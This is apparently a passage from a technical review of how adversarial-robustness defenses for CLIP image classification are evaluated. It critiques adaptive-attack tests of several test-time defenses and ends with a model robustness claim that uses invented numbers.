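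The average of 65.08 percent over 11 datasets comes from the main test. On DTD and Caltech101, V can be no higher than the adaptive results, and the averages on the other nine datasets may also fall under the same attack. Four draws per step is also far fewer than the 64 or so that *DiffBreak* needed for stable gradients. In the main test, increasing the number of random restarts from one to eight reduced accuracy on DTD from 57.6 to 37.8 percent.

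Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient obfuscation does not explain the defense's advantage, because the defense still did better than R-TPT, another test-time defense, under the adaptive attack. On DTD, though, its lead under this attack was only 19.28 to 17.31 percent. The comparison also doesn't show that the attack came close to the worst case for either defense.

Their partial AutoAttack test is another reason for caution. It left 31.86 percent accuracy on DTD at ε = 4/255. The adaptive attack left less than that at 1/255, whether they trained the defense on DTD images or only on ImageNet. A larger budget should leave less accuracy, so the AutoAttack result was well above the worst-case accuracy.

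#### Test-time counterattacks

Xing and colleagues observed that small random noise changes CLIP's features less for an attacked image than for a clean one. Their defense uses this as a warning sign. It adds random noise n to the image and calculates

τ = ‖F(x + n) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖,

where F is CLIP's image encoder. If τ is at least 0.2, the system treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise added. Otherwise, it takes a few gradient steps that push the features as far as possible from where they started, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. This "counterattack" needs no training and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged.

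At ε = 1/255, the defense raised average accuracy under PGD over 16 datasets from 2.70 to 39.17 percent. But the attacker in this test knew CLIP's weights and was unaware of the defense's counterattack. In an appendix, Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step and differentiates through it, but they report no results for it.

An attacker who knew the defense could also try to raise τ above 0.2, so that the system would skip the counterattack and add only random noise. Xing and colleagues tested random noise alone and measured an average accuracy of 3.86 percent. It is an open question whether an attacker can both fool CLIP and raise τ within the same budget, but an adaptive test could answer it.

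The comparison table in *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) includes an outside test of the counterattack defense. With 10 steps of PGD at 1/255, Wang and colleagues measured average accuracies of 24.5 and 30.9 percent on two versions of CLIP. At 4/255, accuracy across four categories of datasets ranged from 1.2 to 14.7 percent under PGD and was at most 0.6 percent under targeted APGD.

Their formulas for these attacks include CLIP but not the counterattack. If the tests followed the formulas, a stronger attack on CLIP alone removed almost all the protection at 4/255, and an attack through the counterattack could only lower the limit on V further. The result doesn't show how the defense would perform at 1/255 against an attacker who knows about it.

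Wang and colleagues' defense needs a similar test. It modifies CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong internal signal, then corrects the images it flags. Their adaptive attack is designed to fool the modified model while keeping the signal weak. It reduced accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 from 39.6 to 27.2 percent, but its gradient did not pass through the correction step. They tried several weights for suppressing the signal and reported accuracy separately for each. Counting an image as correct only if it is classified correctly at every weight would give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

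### A model claim

A good claim gives readers enough detail to judge the attack and repeat it. For a three-stage pipeline with a random autoencoder, it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> The attacker knows all the weights of the autoencoder, foundation model and classifier, and the distribution of the random noise but not its values. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 4/255. We attacked 1,000 test images with 200 steps of PGD, using exact gradients through all three stages averaged over 64 random runs per step, and with a separate attack that uses no gradients. We then classified each attacked image by a majority vote over 50 fresh runs, as the deployed system does. Under both attacks, 38 percent of the images were classified correctly (margin of error 3 points), so worst-case accuracy on these images is at most 38 percent.
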